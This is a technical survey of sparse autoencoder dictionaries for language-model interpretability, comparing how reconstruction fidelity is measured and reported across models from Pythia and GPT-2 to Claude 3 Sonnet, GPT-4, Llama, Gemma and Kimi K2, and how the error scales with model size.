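The total error grew fivefold on longer passages, even though the dictionary was the same and did slightly better outside the dominant direction. Longer passages contain fewer first tokens per thousand, so massive activations contribute less to the total variance. Two papers that report explained variance of 97.6% and 88.1% might therefore have used equally good dictionaries, or even the same one.

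Even without massive activations, reconstruction error would depend on a token's position. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct and suggested that the residual stream holds more features there because more text has come before. Lieberum and colleagues excluded the special start token from training and scoring, and still found that reconstruction error was close to zero on the first tokens and rose at later positions. Tests on short passages therefore tend to give better scores.

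A good reconstruction score is also least informative at the first position. Gao and colleagues report that at layers where the first token's vector is very long, its relative reconstruction error is unusually low, yet splicing in the reconstruction harms the next-token prediction there more than at other positions. They hypothesize that the component that makes the vector long matters for predictions at other tokens but not for the first token's own. This fits Delisle and Tan's later results, because a low relative error on such a vector mostly reflects how well the long component was reconstructed, not the rest.

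The choice of text has a similar effect. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that more frequent short token sequences have lower reconstruction error and activate fewer latents. So a test set full of stock phrases will produce a higher score than one full of rare names or unusual code. Lieberum and colleagues evaluated Gemma Scope on text from the same distribution as its training text, which is standard practice but doesn't show how well the autoencoders reconstruct other kinds of text.

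### Dictionaries for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how much structure a dictionary finds in a target model with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. They compared trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with the same models before training, and with versions whose weights they had replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance. For each version they trained TopK SAEs with 64 times as many latents as dimensions and k = 32.

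Explained variance was broadly similar for the trained and randomized models. It was often far lower in a control where the researchers replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise. High explained variance evidently depends on regular input, which the randomized models still received.

Part of the explanation may be simple algebra. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives another sparse sum with the same strengths:

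$$x = \sum_i z_i w_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Wx = \sum_i z_i\,(W w_i)$$

A given token always starts from the same embedding, and tokens in text already form a sparse signal. Random layers can preserve this structure, or even strengthen it, without computing anything useful. Heap and colleagues found some support for both possibilities in toy models but didn't settle which matters more.

Most latents in the randomized models responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. Explained variance doesn't reflect this difference. The comparison may even have favored the trained models, because they have a dominant direction that can raise the score and untrained models don't.

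High explained variance on a trained model doesn't by itself show that the dictionary captured something the model learned. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained models, and their results don't support that. Explained variance was still useful for detecting poor dictionaries. For Pythia-1B, SAEs trained on 1 million tokens scored much lower than SAEs trained on 1 billion.

### Same score, different dictionary

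Researchers can randomize the dictionary instead of the target model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. A fully trained SAE explained 85% of the variance. An SAE with decoder directions fixed at random values, and only the encoder and offsets trained, explained 43%, or 57% if the random directions matched the overall spread of real activations. When the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, the SAE explained 79%.

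The 79% is less damning than it appears, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction, which leaves plenty of room for learning. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 lowered the explained variance to 69%. The SAEs with completely fixed directions are the better baseline, and they suggest that roughly half to two thirds of the trained SAE's score at this L0 requires no learned directions.

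In defense of explained variance, the fully trained SAE scored higher on it in all 30 comparisons that Korznikov and colleagues tested for significance. It scored higher in only about two thirds of comparisons on two other common tests, which check whether single latents identify concepts and whether editing latents changes the right facts.

Tests on synthetic data, where the true directions are known, show that SAEs can explain nearly the same share of variance while recovering very different shares of those directions. In one experiment, 100-dimensional activations were built from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and each SAE had exactly the right width and sparsity. When some directions were much more frequent than others, four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered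 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Real models may be easier, because 20 active directions is a lot for 100 dimensions.

Real models have no known set of true features to check an SAE against, but researchers can train the same SAE several times from different random starting points and compare the latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with 131,000-latent SAEs on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features recurred across runs. Latents can differ between runs even when the score excludes the dominant direction. In one GPT-2 experiment by Delisle and Tan, five runs left almost the same share of the remaining variance unexplained (13.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points), but on average only 46% of one run's latents had a close match in another.

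## What has been reported from 2023 to 2026?

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers went from training sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer to training them on a model with a trillion parameters. In 2023 and 2024, researchers working on small models usually measured how much splicing the reconstruction into the target model harmed its performance. Releases for the largest open models mostly provide examples of interpretable latents, with no measure of what the reconstruction loses.

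### The first results on small models

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured how much of an MLP's contribution their dictionaries preserved in a model with one attention layer and one 512-neuron MLP. They chose a small model partly because they expected it to have fewer features than larger models, so a dictionary that took little compute to train might cover all of them. They trained the dictionaries on 8 billion activation vectors with an L1 penalty. During training, they periodically looked for latents that had stopped activating and reset them to match inputs the dictionary was reconstructing badly.

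The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, with 4,096 latents, recovered 79% of the loss relative to zero ablation. If removing the MLP raised the loss by 0.5 nats, splicing in the reconstructions would raise it by about 0.1. Another dictionary, with 131,072 latents and the same sparsity penalty, recovered 94.5%, so the improvement comes from the greater width.

They called how much of the MLP the latents explain "the question we're least able to answer" and advised readers to treat both percentages with caution. They expected a long tail of features, in which each further gain in loss recovered takes more latents than the last. Their two results are consistent with that, since using 32 times as many latents reduced the unrecovered share by a factor of only 3.8, from 21% to 5.5%.

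Bricken and colleagues also doubted that every latent was interpretable, so the 79% measures how much the dictionary preserves, not how much a person could explain. A stricter test would replace each latent's value with one that a language model predicts from a written explanation of the latent. They estimated that a naive version of this test, with 100,000 latents, would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single 4,096-token passage at 2023 prices.

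A few weeks earlier, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had reported a splicing result for Pythia-70M, which has six layers. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its cross-entropy loss, from 25 to 40. The added loss is therefore

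$$\ln 40 - \ln 25 = 3.69 - 3.22 = 0.47 \text{ nats}$$

With the autoencoder's reconstruction spliced in, the language model gave the correct token 37.5% less probability, on geometric average. If loss scales with compute to the power of −0.05, the spliced model performs like one trained with about 7% of the original pretraining compute, close to the 10% reported for GPT-4 with a much wider dictionary.

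Cunningham and colleagues used a much less demanding training method than Bricken and colleagues. They trained each dictionary on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, which took less than an hour on one GPU. The encoder and decoder shared the same weight matrix. The decoder had no offset, so the latents had to reproduce the average activation as well as the variation around it.

This worked better in the residual stream than in MLPs. In some MLP dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active enough to interpret automatically. Bricken and colleagues trained far wider MLP dictionaries, but on a simpler model. They also used at least 160 times as much data and a procedure for reviving dead latents.

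The perplexity of 40 also comes from only one setting of the sparsity penalty. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty, unexplained variance changed smoothly with the number of active latents, and no setting stood out as the natural one. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts. A weaker penalty would probably have given a lower perplexity, but with more active latents per token.

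### Open dictionaries for GPT-2

GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model whose weights OpenAI released in 2019, became a common test case in early 2024. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, an interim report from the winter of 2023–24, described publicly available sparse autoencoders for the model's attention outputs. They often recovered more than 80% of the loss that removing those outputs would add. Even where the score was near 80%, the added loss may have been small, because removing one layer's attention output tends to raise the loss far less than removing the residual stream.

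The most systematic GPT-2 figures from that year come from Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. They trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 8, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304 latents, and scored each one against both zero and mean ablation:

| Width | L0 | Mean squared error | Loss recovered (zero ablation) | Loss recovered (mean ablation) |
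|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

For the widest dictionary, the unrecovered share is 2.0% against zero ablation and 3.0% against mean ablation. Both percentages describe the same added loss, so mean ablation raises the loss about two thirds as much as zero ablation at this layer. The choice of baseline matters here, but much less than in a model where zeroing the stream raises the loss far above that of uniform guessing.

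The first doubling of width reduced the squared error by 18%, and the last reduced it by 5%. Part of the first reduction may come from the rise in L0, from 35.2 to 39.5, rather than from the extra latents.

Some new latents in a wider dictionary mostly make the code sparser instead of reducing the error. Bussmann and Leask found that 657 latents in the 1,536-latent dictionary had no close match in the 768-latent one, meaning no direction with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary lowered its squared error by almost 10%. Most of the other 879 latents increased the error when added one at a time, because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information and the reconstruction then included it twice.

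Bussmann and Leask also built combined dictionaries from the unmatched latents of dictionaries of several widths. One with 40,214 latents had a lower squared error than the trained dictionary with 98,304. But the combined dictionaries use many more latents per token (a higher L0). At a width of about 10,500, L0 was 110, compared with 44 for a slightly wider trained dictionary. They say that the higher L0 makes a fair comparison difficult.

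Of two more dictionaries trained at layer 3 of Pythia-410M, the one with 16,384 latents had a squared error of 0.024 and recovered 98.3% of the loss against zero ablation. The widest GPT-2 dictionary recovered nearly as much, 98.0%, but its squared error was 48 times as large. Squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so raw values from different target models can't be compared until they are divided by the variance.

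### Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They used the residual stream because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP activations, so training took less compute. They chose the middle layer because they expected it to contain abstract features.

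The dictionaries had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. They used ReLU and an L1 penalty, like the one-layer dictionaries, but the penalty now multiplied each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction. Making a direction longer and its latent's value proportionally smaller left this penalty the same, so the directions no longer needed a fixed length.

Before the largest run, the researchers trained many smaller dictionaries to find the best way to divide a compute budget between width and training time. The lowest achievable training loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, and the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. The training loss combines squared error with the sparsity penalty, so it can fall because the reconstruction improves or because the latents become sparser. The power law therefore doesn't show how fidelity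 scales with compute.

Templeton and colleagues report that each of their three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. Because they give one lower bound for all three, readers can't tell how much more variance the 34-million-latent dictionary explained than the 1-million-latent one.

Many of the additional latents were dead, meaning that they did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens:

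| Width | Dead latents | Live latents, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

Making the autoencoder 32 times wider increased the number of live latents 11-fold. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead latents. They also believed that shrinkage from the L1 penalty was significantly harming the autoencoders, whatever their width or training budget.

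The autoencoders were trained on activations from the fine-tuned model that customers used, but the training text resembled part of Claude's pretraining data and contained no conversations in Anthropic's fine-tuning format. Explained variance measured on ordinary text may not apply to the chats that such a model mostly handles.

Anthropic withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and the units on some plots, citing safety and competition. The paper by Templeton and colleagues also doesn't report added loss, loss recovered or compute-equivalent for any of the dictionaries, so outsiders can't tell how well Claude would have predicted text with the reconstructions in place of its original activations. The researchers thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, and that finding them in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training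 Claude had.

### Large open models

Lieberum and colleagues noted that, by the summer of 2024, most dictionaries for modern models covered the residual stream at a single layer, and many of the target models were proprietary. Open releases soon widened the coverage. *Llama Scope* (2024) consists of 256 dictionaries for Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, covering four locations in each of its 32 layers at widths of about 32,000 and 128,000. The dictionaries at one location are transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a vector. The others are SAEs, with k set to 50.

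At layer 15, splicing added 0.162 nats to the base model's loss, which means about 15% less probability for the correct token. It added 0.090 nats to the loss of the instruction-tuned version of Llama, or about 9% less probability, although the dictionaries came from the base model. This suggests that a dictionary can still work after the target model is fine-tuned. The smaller increase doesn't show that the dictionaries suit the tuned model better, because the two models may have different original losses on the test text. Like *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, *Llama Scope* computes explained variance without subtracting the mean activation.

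In December 2024, Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, described a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024, *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*). The model card lists the dictionary's location as layer 50 and its L0 as 121. The card for Goodfire's Llama 3.1 8B dictionary lists layer 19 and an L0 of 91. Neither card includes explained variance or the loss after splicing.

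These two dictionaries could have made a useful comparison, but the measurements of how much each one loses in reconstruction are missing. Goodfire trained both on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and started from a training recipe that Anthropic had published in April 2024, a month before the Claude results. Both layers are also at about 60% of their model's depth.

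Goodfire deleted latents associated with harmful content before releasing the dictionaries, so any measurement would have to specify which version it used. McGrath and colleagues report that about 30% of latents were removed for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model, including dead latents. Removing a dead latent has almost no effect on the reconstruction, but removing a live one creates new errors on the text that used to activate it, so the released dictionaries may reconstruct violent or criminal material worse than the originals did.

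McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their dictionaries "only capture a fraction of model computation", partly because training data was limited and partly because no SAE yet reconstructs activations completely. Goodfire used the dictionaries mainly for steering, or changing a model's behavior by raising or lowering chosen latents. In their experience, narrower and sparser dictionaries were better for steering, even though they generally reconstruct activations less well.

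In 2025, Goodfire released two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes the training data, a custom set of reasoning text for one dictionary and a large set of mathematical problems for the other, but gives no width, L0 or fidelity figures. The model card, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, has no fidelity figure either. Its name suggests layer 37. According to the card, one of the original uploads was incorrect and Goodfire later replaced it. If Goodfire published the loss after splicing, users could check that they had loaded the right weights.

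Reconstruction would also be hard to score on R1. Attention sinks usually occur at the beginning of a model's response, but Goodfire found them several words into R1's, near the end of stock openings such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". An explained variance score that excludes only the first token of a passage would therefore still include them. Goodfire also found that the active latents changed markedly between the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer, so a score from one part might not apply to the others.

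The largest target model so far is Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting 3 billion activation vectors from one layer of the model's residual stream and training a dictionary on them. Collecting the activations takes about six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each, and they fill roughly 33 terabytes after compression. The post is about the engineering and gives no figures for the dictionary's width, L0 or fidelity.

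Goodfire argues that larger models need more training data for their dictionaries because they encode more concepts and finer distinctions. Yet the Kimi dictionary was trained on less than half as many vectors as Bricken and colleagues used for a one-layer model. Goodfire calls the Kimi dictionary an initial pass, and later ones may use more data. A poor score on Kimi could be due to too little training data just as easily as to the model itself.

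### What laboratories disclose

The proprietary models with published fidelity figures include Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Those figures date from May and June 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, and the figures can't be applied to them.

Added loss is hard to interpret without the target model's original loss, which a company may want to keep secret for commercial reasons. Loss recovered and the compute-equivalent are ratios, so Gao and colleagues could summarize the damage to GPT-4 without stating its loss alongside them. Anthropic could in principle have done the same for Claude 3 Sonnet.

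Google has released dictionaries for its open Gemma models, including Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2. When both the model and the dictionary are public, other researchers can check the original figures or compute new ones, as Delisle and Tan did when they separated the dominant direction from the rest. Once a model's weights are public, outsiders can also train their own dictionaries. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, hosts an outside researcher's dictionaries for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

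Public weights are less helpful when few people can run the model. A researcher with several GPUs could measure the added loss of Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B dictionary, but Goodfire says R1 is difficult for most independent researchers to run. For models of R1's size, the people who trained the dictionary may be the only ones able to publish its fidelity soon.

### The figures side by side

The table lists the main results by date, along with two from 2026 for comparison. Cells are blank where the researchers gave no value with the result.

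| Date | Target model | Location | Width | L0 or k | Metric | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Pythia-70M | Layer 2, residual stream | | | Added loss | 0.47 nats |
| Oct 2023 | One-layer transformer | MLP activations | 4,096 | | Loss recovered (zero ablation) | 79% |
| Oct 2023 | One-layer transformer | MLP activations | 131,072 | | Loss recovered (zero ablation) | 94.5% |
| Winter 2023–24 | GPT-2 small | Attention outputs | | | Loss recovered | Often above 80% |
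| May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle layer, residual stream | 1.0, 4.2 and 33.6 million | Under 300 | Explained variance | At least 65% |
| June 2024 | GPT-4 | One layer, residual stream | 16 million | | Loss recovered (zero ablation) | 98.2% |
| June 2024 | GPT-4 | One layer, residual stream | 16 million | | Compute-equivalent | 10% |
| 2024 | GPT-2 small | Layer 8, residual stream | 3,072 | 42.4 | Loss recovered (zero ablation) | 95.5% |
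| 2024 | GPT-2 small | Layer 8, residual stream | 98,304 | 43.9 | Loss recovered (zero ablation) | 98.0% |
| 2024 | Pythia-410M | Layer 3, residual stream | 16,384 | 43.2 | Loss recovered (zero ablation) | 98.3% |
| Oct 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 15 | 32,000 or 128,000 | 50 | Added loss | 0.162 nats |
| Dec 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Layer 19 | | 91 | | |
| Dec 2024 | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Layer 50 | | 121 | | |
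| 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Layer 37 | | | | |
| 2026 | Qwen-2.5-7B | Middle layer, residual stream | 14,336 | 64 | Explained variance | 99.96% |
| 2026 | Qwen2.5-3B | Layer 12 | 16,384 | | Loss recovered (zero ablation) | 98.3% |
| | Kimi K2 Thinking | One layer, residual stream | | | | |

The share of loss recovered, shown in the last column, depends partly on which part of the model a dictionary reconstructs. The one-layer model's dictionary, with 4,096 latents, recovered 79% of the loss for an MLP. GPT-2's, with 3,072 latents, recovered 95.5% for the residual stream, where zero ablation does much more damage. For the same reason, the two dictionaries for layer 13 of Gemma-7B differed by 23 points, more than the 16.5 points between these two rows. The higher figure for GPT-2 is therefore not evidence that larger models are easier to reconstruct.

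A dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet is known only to have explained at least 65%, even though it had more than 2,000 times as many latents and could use several times as many per token. Most of the Qwen score comes from the dominant direction in that model's activations. No such breakdown is available for Claude, so it is unclear which dictionary captured more of the other directions.

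Results for Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B can be compared by added loss, a metric that needs no ablation. It was 0.47 nats in the smaller model and 0.162 in the larger, a difference of about 0.31. But the SAEs also differed in activation function, sparsity method and amount of training. Training length could account for the whole difference. In the Pythia-70M runs from *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, ten times as much SAE training lowered the loss increase by about 17 percentage points. If the original loss was about 3.2 nats, as in Cunningham and colleagues' test, that is an improvement of more than 0.5 nats with no change in the target model.

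## What happens when only the target model grows?

An experiment can't change only the target model's size, because larger models usually have longer activation vectors, and researchers then have to decide whether to enlarge the SAE dictionaries too, and by how much. The most useful evidence comes from researchers who applied one SAE recipe to several models, ideally of the same family. They mostly kept the number of active latents constant, and when they did, their SAEs explained less of the variance in larger models' activations. It isn't clear that the same would happen if the number of active latents grew with the model.

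### What to hold fixed

The residual stream has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B. Suppose a researcher has a dictionary for the smaller model with 2,048 latents and k = 64, and wants an equivalent one for the larger model. There are at least four candidates:

| What stays the same | k | Width |
|---|---|---|
| k and width | 64 | 2,048 |
| k and latents per dimension | 64 | 16,384 |
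| k per dimension and latents per dimension | 512 | 16,384 |
| k and the SAE's share of compute | 64 | about 87,000 |

The last row follows from counting weights. An SAE has about 2nd of them, where n is its width and d the dimension of the activations. A transformer with L layers has roughly 12Ld², leaving out the embeddings. If both SAEs train on the same number of tokens, and both target models did too, then the SAE's share of compute is proportional to

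$$\frac{2nd}{12Ld^2} = \frac{n}{6Ld}$$

To keep the SAE's number of weights a constant fraction of the model's, its width has to grow in proportion to the model's depth times its dimension. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-6.9B, the depth grows from 6 layers to 32 and the dimension grows 8-fold, so the width must grow 43-fold. If the width stays at four latents per dimension, it grows only 8-fold, and the SAE goes from having 11% as many weights as the model to 2%.

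The choice matters because a dictionary can miss a concept either by lacking a direction for it or by having no room for it among the k active latents. For example, the smaller model might use 2,000 concepts, with 50 present on a typical token, and the larger one 50,000, with 200 present. The original dictionary could cover everything in the smaller model. In the larger model, the dictionary in the third row has room for all 200 concepts on a token but directions for only a third of the 50,000. The dictionary in the fourth row has enough directions but room for only 64 concepts at a time. The first two dictionaries have both problems.

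Each rule suits a different purpose. A fixed k makes sense if people will read the active latents, because the number per token stays the same. Raising k in proportion to the dimension tests whether the larger model's activations are as compressible as the smaller model's. A fixed share of compute tests whether interpretability could keep up as training budgets grow.

### The GPT-4 family

Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on a series of increasingly large models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup, including GPT-4 itself. They used the residual stream five sixths of the way through each model, held k at 32 and varied the width. Larger target models needed more latents to reach the same squared error. The exponent was also worse for larger models, so each doubling of the width removed a smaller fraction of their error, and their disadvantage grew as the dictionaries got wider.

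This evidence is strong in some respects. The models share a design, so differences between model families can't explain the result. Rescaling the activation vectors should also keep a few very long ones from dominating the score. The result fits the paper's hypothesis that a model with broad abilities needs many sparse features to represent its state.

Because they varied the width, their curves can in principle be used to answer the question for several rules about width, but not for other values of k. This gap is serious because a larger k lowers the error at a given width and, in Gao and colleagues' fit for GPT-4, also makes error fall faster as width grows. The fitted exponent on width is about 0.16 at k = 32 and 0.22 at k = 128. Halving the part of the error that width can remove would therefore take about 71 times as many latents at k = 32 and 23 times as many at k = 128. If larger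 targets were allowed a larger k, some, and perhaps all, of their disadvantage might disappear.

The ratio of 32 latents to the model's dimension is lower in GPT-4 than in the smaller related models, but outsiders can't tell by how much because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's dimension. The comparison also uses squared error rather than the loss after splicing.

### One recipe on nine models

Delisle and Tan applied another rule to models whose dimensions are public. They trained every dictionary on a middle layer with four latents per dimension, k = 64 and the same training budget. Their results are ordered here by dimension, with the variance outside the dominant direction in its own column:

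| Target model | Dimension | k as share of dimension | Total FVU | FVU outside the dominant direction | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 12.5% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 0.176 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 8.3% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 8.3% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 0.159 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 3.1% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 0.108 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 2.8% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 0.089 |
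| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 1.8% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 1.8% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1.6% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1.6% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |

Within the Pythia family, the error outside the dominant direction rose with each increase in model size, from 11.3% to 28.4%. The total error more than halved between Pythia-70M and Pythia-1.4B, however, because the dominant direction's share of the variance grew from 82% to 96%. Judged by explained variance alone, Pythia-1.4B would seem easier to reconstruct than Pythia-70M, although its dictionary misses twice as much of the variance outside that direction.

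In Gemma 2, the error outside the dominant direction rose only slightly, from 20.8% to 21.7%. The total error rose much more, from 4.7% to 6.7%, mainly because the dominant direction's share fell from 78% to 69%. The total error therefore exaggerates the effect of model size in Gemma 2, and in another family it shows the opposite effect.

Models with the same dimension had similar errors even when they came from different families. The errors for GPT-2 and Pythia-160M were within one percentage point of each other, and those for Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B were within about three. Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B had similar errors (21.8% and 21.5%) only when Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training. Without that step, the errors were 33.0% and 21.7%. The dimension, or something that grows with it, seems to matter more than the family.

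Delisle and Tan also trained dictionaries on Llama-3.1-70B, which has 8,192 dimensions, but they did not report the reconstruction error for it. That result would have extended the comparison to a model more than seven times the size of the largest one in the table.

### How much of the increase comes from fixing k?

A simpler method gives a way to check whether larger models are hard for SAEs in particular. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions that hold the most variance and uses the same ones for every token. Delisle and Tan gave it 64 directions besides the dominant one and measured how much of the remaining variance it missed:

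| Target model | PCA error | SAE error | SAE error as share of PCA error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 33.6% | 11.6% | 35% |
| Pythia-160M | 43.9% | 15.1% | 34% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66.0% | 22.9% | 35% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 74.5% | 28.2% | 38% |

(The SAE errors differ slightly from those above because this test used training activations.)

The SAEs' error and PCA's error rose at nearly the same rate. The larger models spread their activity over more directions, so any method limited to 64 numbers per token loses more. If the SAEs' error had stayed at 35% of PCA's throughout, it would still have reached about 26% in Pythia-6.9B. The SAEs improved with model size relative to a stronger baseline, which picks the best 64 components separately for each token. Their error was 55% of that baseline's in Pythia-70M and 44% in Pythia-6.9B.

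None of these comparisons raised k in proportion to the dimension, but the effect can be roughly estimated. For Pythia-6.9B, matching the smallest model's ratio of k to dimension would mean k = 512, or three doublings. In a separate GPT-2 experiment by Delisle and Tan, raising k from 32 to 64 lowered the error outside the dominant direction by 19%, and raising it to 128 lowered the error by another 24%. Three reductions of that size would bring Pythia-6.9B's error from 28.4% to between 13% and 15%, not far above the 11.3% for Pythia-70M. In released dictionaries for Gemma 2, doubling the number of active latents lowers the error by only 14% to 20%. At that rate, three doublings would bring Pythia-6.9B's error to between 14% and 18%.

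By either estimate, more than half of the increase goes away, but this is an extrapolation from other models. Even if it holds, an explanation of one token would involve 512 latents instead of 64.

Undertraining is another possible explanation. Every dictionary was trained on the same 5 million activations for the same 20,000 steps, or about 16 passes through the data, but the Pythia-6.9B dictionary has eight times as many latents as the Pythia-70M one. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows with the number of latents raised to a power of about 0.6 for GPT-2 and 0.65 for GPT-4. By that rule, the larger dictionary needed 3.5 to 3.9 times as much training as the smaller one, but it received the same amount.

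The latents show signs of this. In one run for each model, 98% of the Pythia-70M dictionary's latents were active on more than about one token in a thousand, compared with 56% of the Pythia-6.9B dictionary's. Part of that gap is unavoidable because the larger dictionary shares the same 64 active places among eight times as many latents, so each is active less often on average.

The large dictionary's error was 28.2% on training activations and 28.4% on test text, so it did not simply memorize its data. More training steps might have lowered both errors. But PCA's error rose in nearly the same proportion, and PCA has no long training run to cut short, so undertraining probably accounts for only a small part of the increase.

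### Added loss by size

The loss added by splicing follows a different pattern. Of the nine models, Pythia-70M has the lowest error outside the dominant direction but the second-highest added loss. Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same dimension, number of layers and dictionary settings, but splicing adds nearly three times as much loss in the Pythia model.

Within Pythia, the added loss fell over the first three sizes and then more than doubled. The dominant direction isn't the main cause of the jump, because the dictionary trained without it still added 0.213 nats in Pythia-6.9B. These figures come from one dictionary per model and about 17,600 predictions, so another training run might give a less extreme result.

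The intact models provide a rough scale for these losses. On the test text, Pythia-1.4B had a loss of 3.190 without splicing. Pythia-6.9B, which is about five times as large, had a loss of 2.967 without splicing and 3.205 with the dictionary in place. Splicing raised the larger model's loss by 0.238, slightly more than the 0.223 difference between the two intact models.

All the Pythia models were trained on the same number of tokens, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. Interpolating the loss against the logarithm of parameter count gives compute-equivalents of about 80% for Pythia-160M, 74% for Pythia-1.4B and 19% for Pythia-6.9B. From Pythia-160M to Pythia-1.4B, the added loss fell by a third, but the compute-equivalent still got slightly worse because the loss curve flattens as models grow.

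Gemma 2 did better. Its 9-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.965 after splicing, below the 3.107 of the intact 2-billion-parameter model, and kept about 64% of the improvement from the larger size. Added loss shows no consistent trend across model sizes, though the comparison covers only two sizes in one family and four in the other.

### Gemma Scope at two sizes

The Gemma Scope dictionaries had far more training, so undertraining is less of a concern. They also come in the same widths for different target models, so researchers can hold the width fixed while the target grows. Delisle and Tan measured 24 of these dictionaries on WikiText, 12 for Gemma-2-2B and 12 for Gemma-2-9B.

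The dictionaries differ in L0, so the table lists each error adjusted to an L0 of 60, using a power law fitted to the two dictionaries available at each layer and width. "Early", "middle" and "late" mean roughly a quarter, half and seven eighths of the way through the model.

| Layer | Width (2B / 9B) | Total FVU (2B / 9B) | FVU outside the dominant direction (2B / 9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 16,000 / 16,000 | 19.9% / 26.2% | 21.0% / 27.2% |
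| Middle | 16,000 / 16,000 | 22.3% / 21.8% | 27.8% / 33.9% |
| Late | 16,000 / 16,000 | 26.0% / 29.4% | 27.1% / 30.9% |
| Early | 64,000 / 128,000 | 15.1% / 16.4% | 15.9% / 17.0% |
| Middle | 64,000 / 128,000 | 18.7% / 17.3% | 23.3% / 27.0% |
| Late | 64,000 / 128,000 | 21.0% / 21.2% | 21.9% / 22.2% |

At equal width and L0, error outside the dominant direction was 14% to 29% higher in the larger model than in the smaller one. One pair of early-layer dictionaries shows the same pattern without any adjustment. The 9B dictionary missed 23.6% of the variance outside the dominant direction with 114 active latents, and the 2B dictionary missed 23.8% with 38. The larger model needed three times as many active latents to reach about the same error, although its dimension is only 1.6 times as large.

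At the middle layer, the total FVU is again misleading, because it is slightly lower for the 9B model even though the error outside the dominant direction is clearly higher.

The gap narrowed to between 2% and 16% when the larger model had a dictionary twice as wide as the smaller model's. The 9B model still did slightly worse, even though it had 37 latents per dimension and the 2B model had 28. This fits the nearly flat result for Gemma 2 in Delisle and Tan's own dictionaries, whose width grew with the dimension. At least in this family, larger models are harder to reconstruct partly because the dictionary is not widened too.

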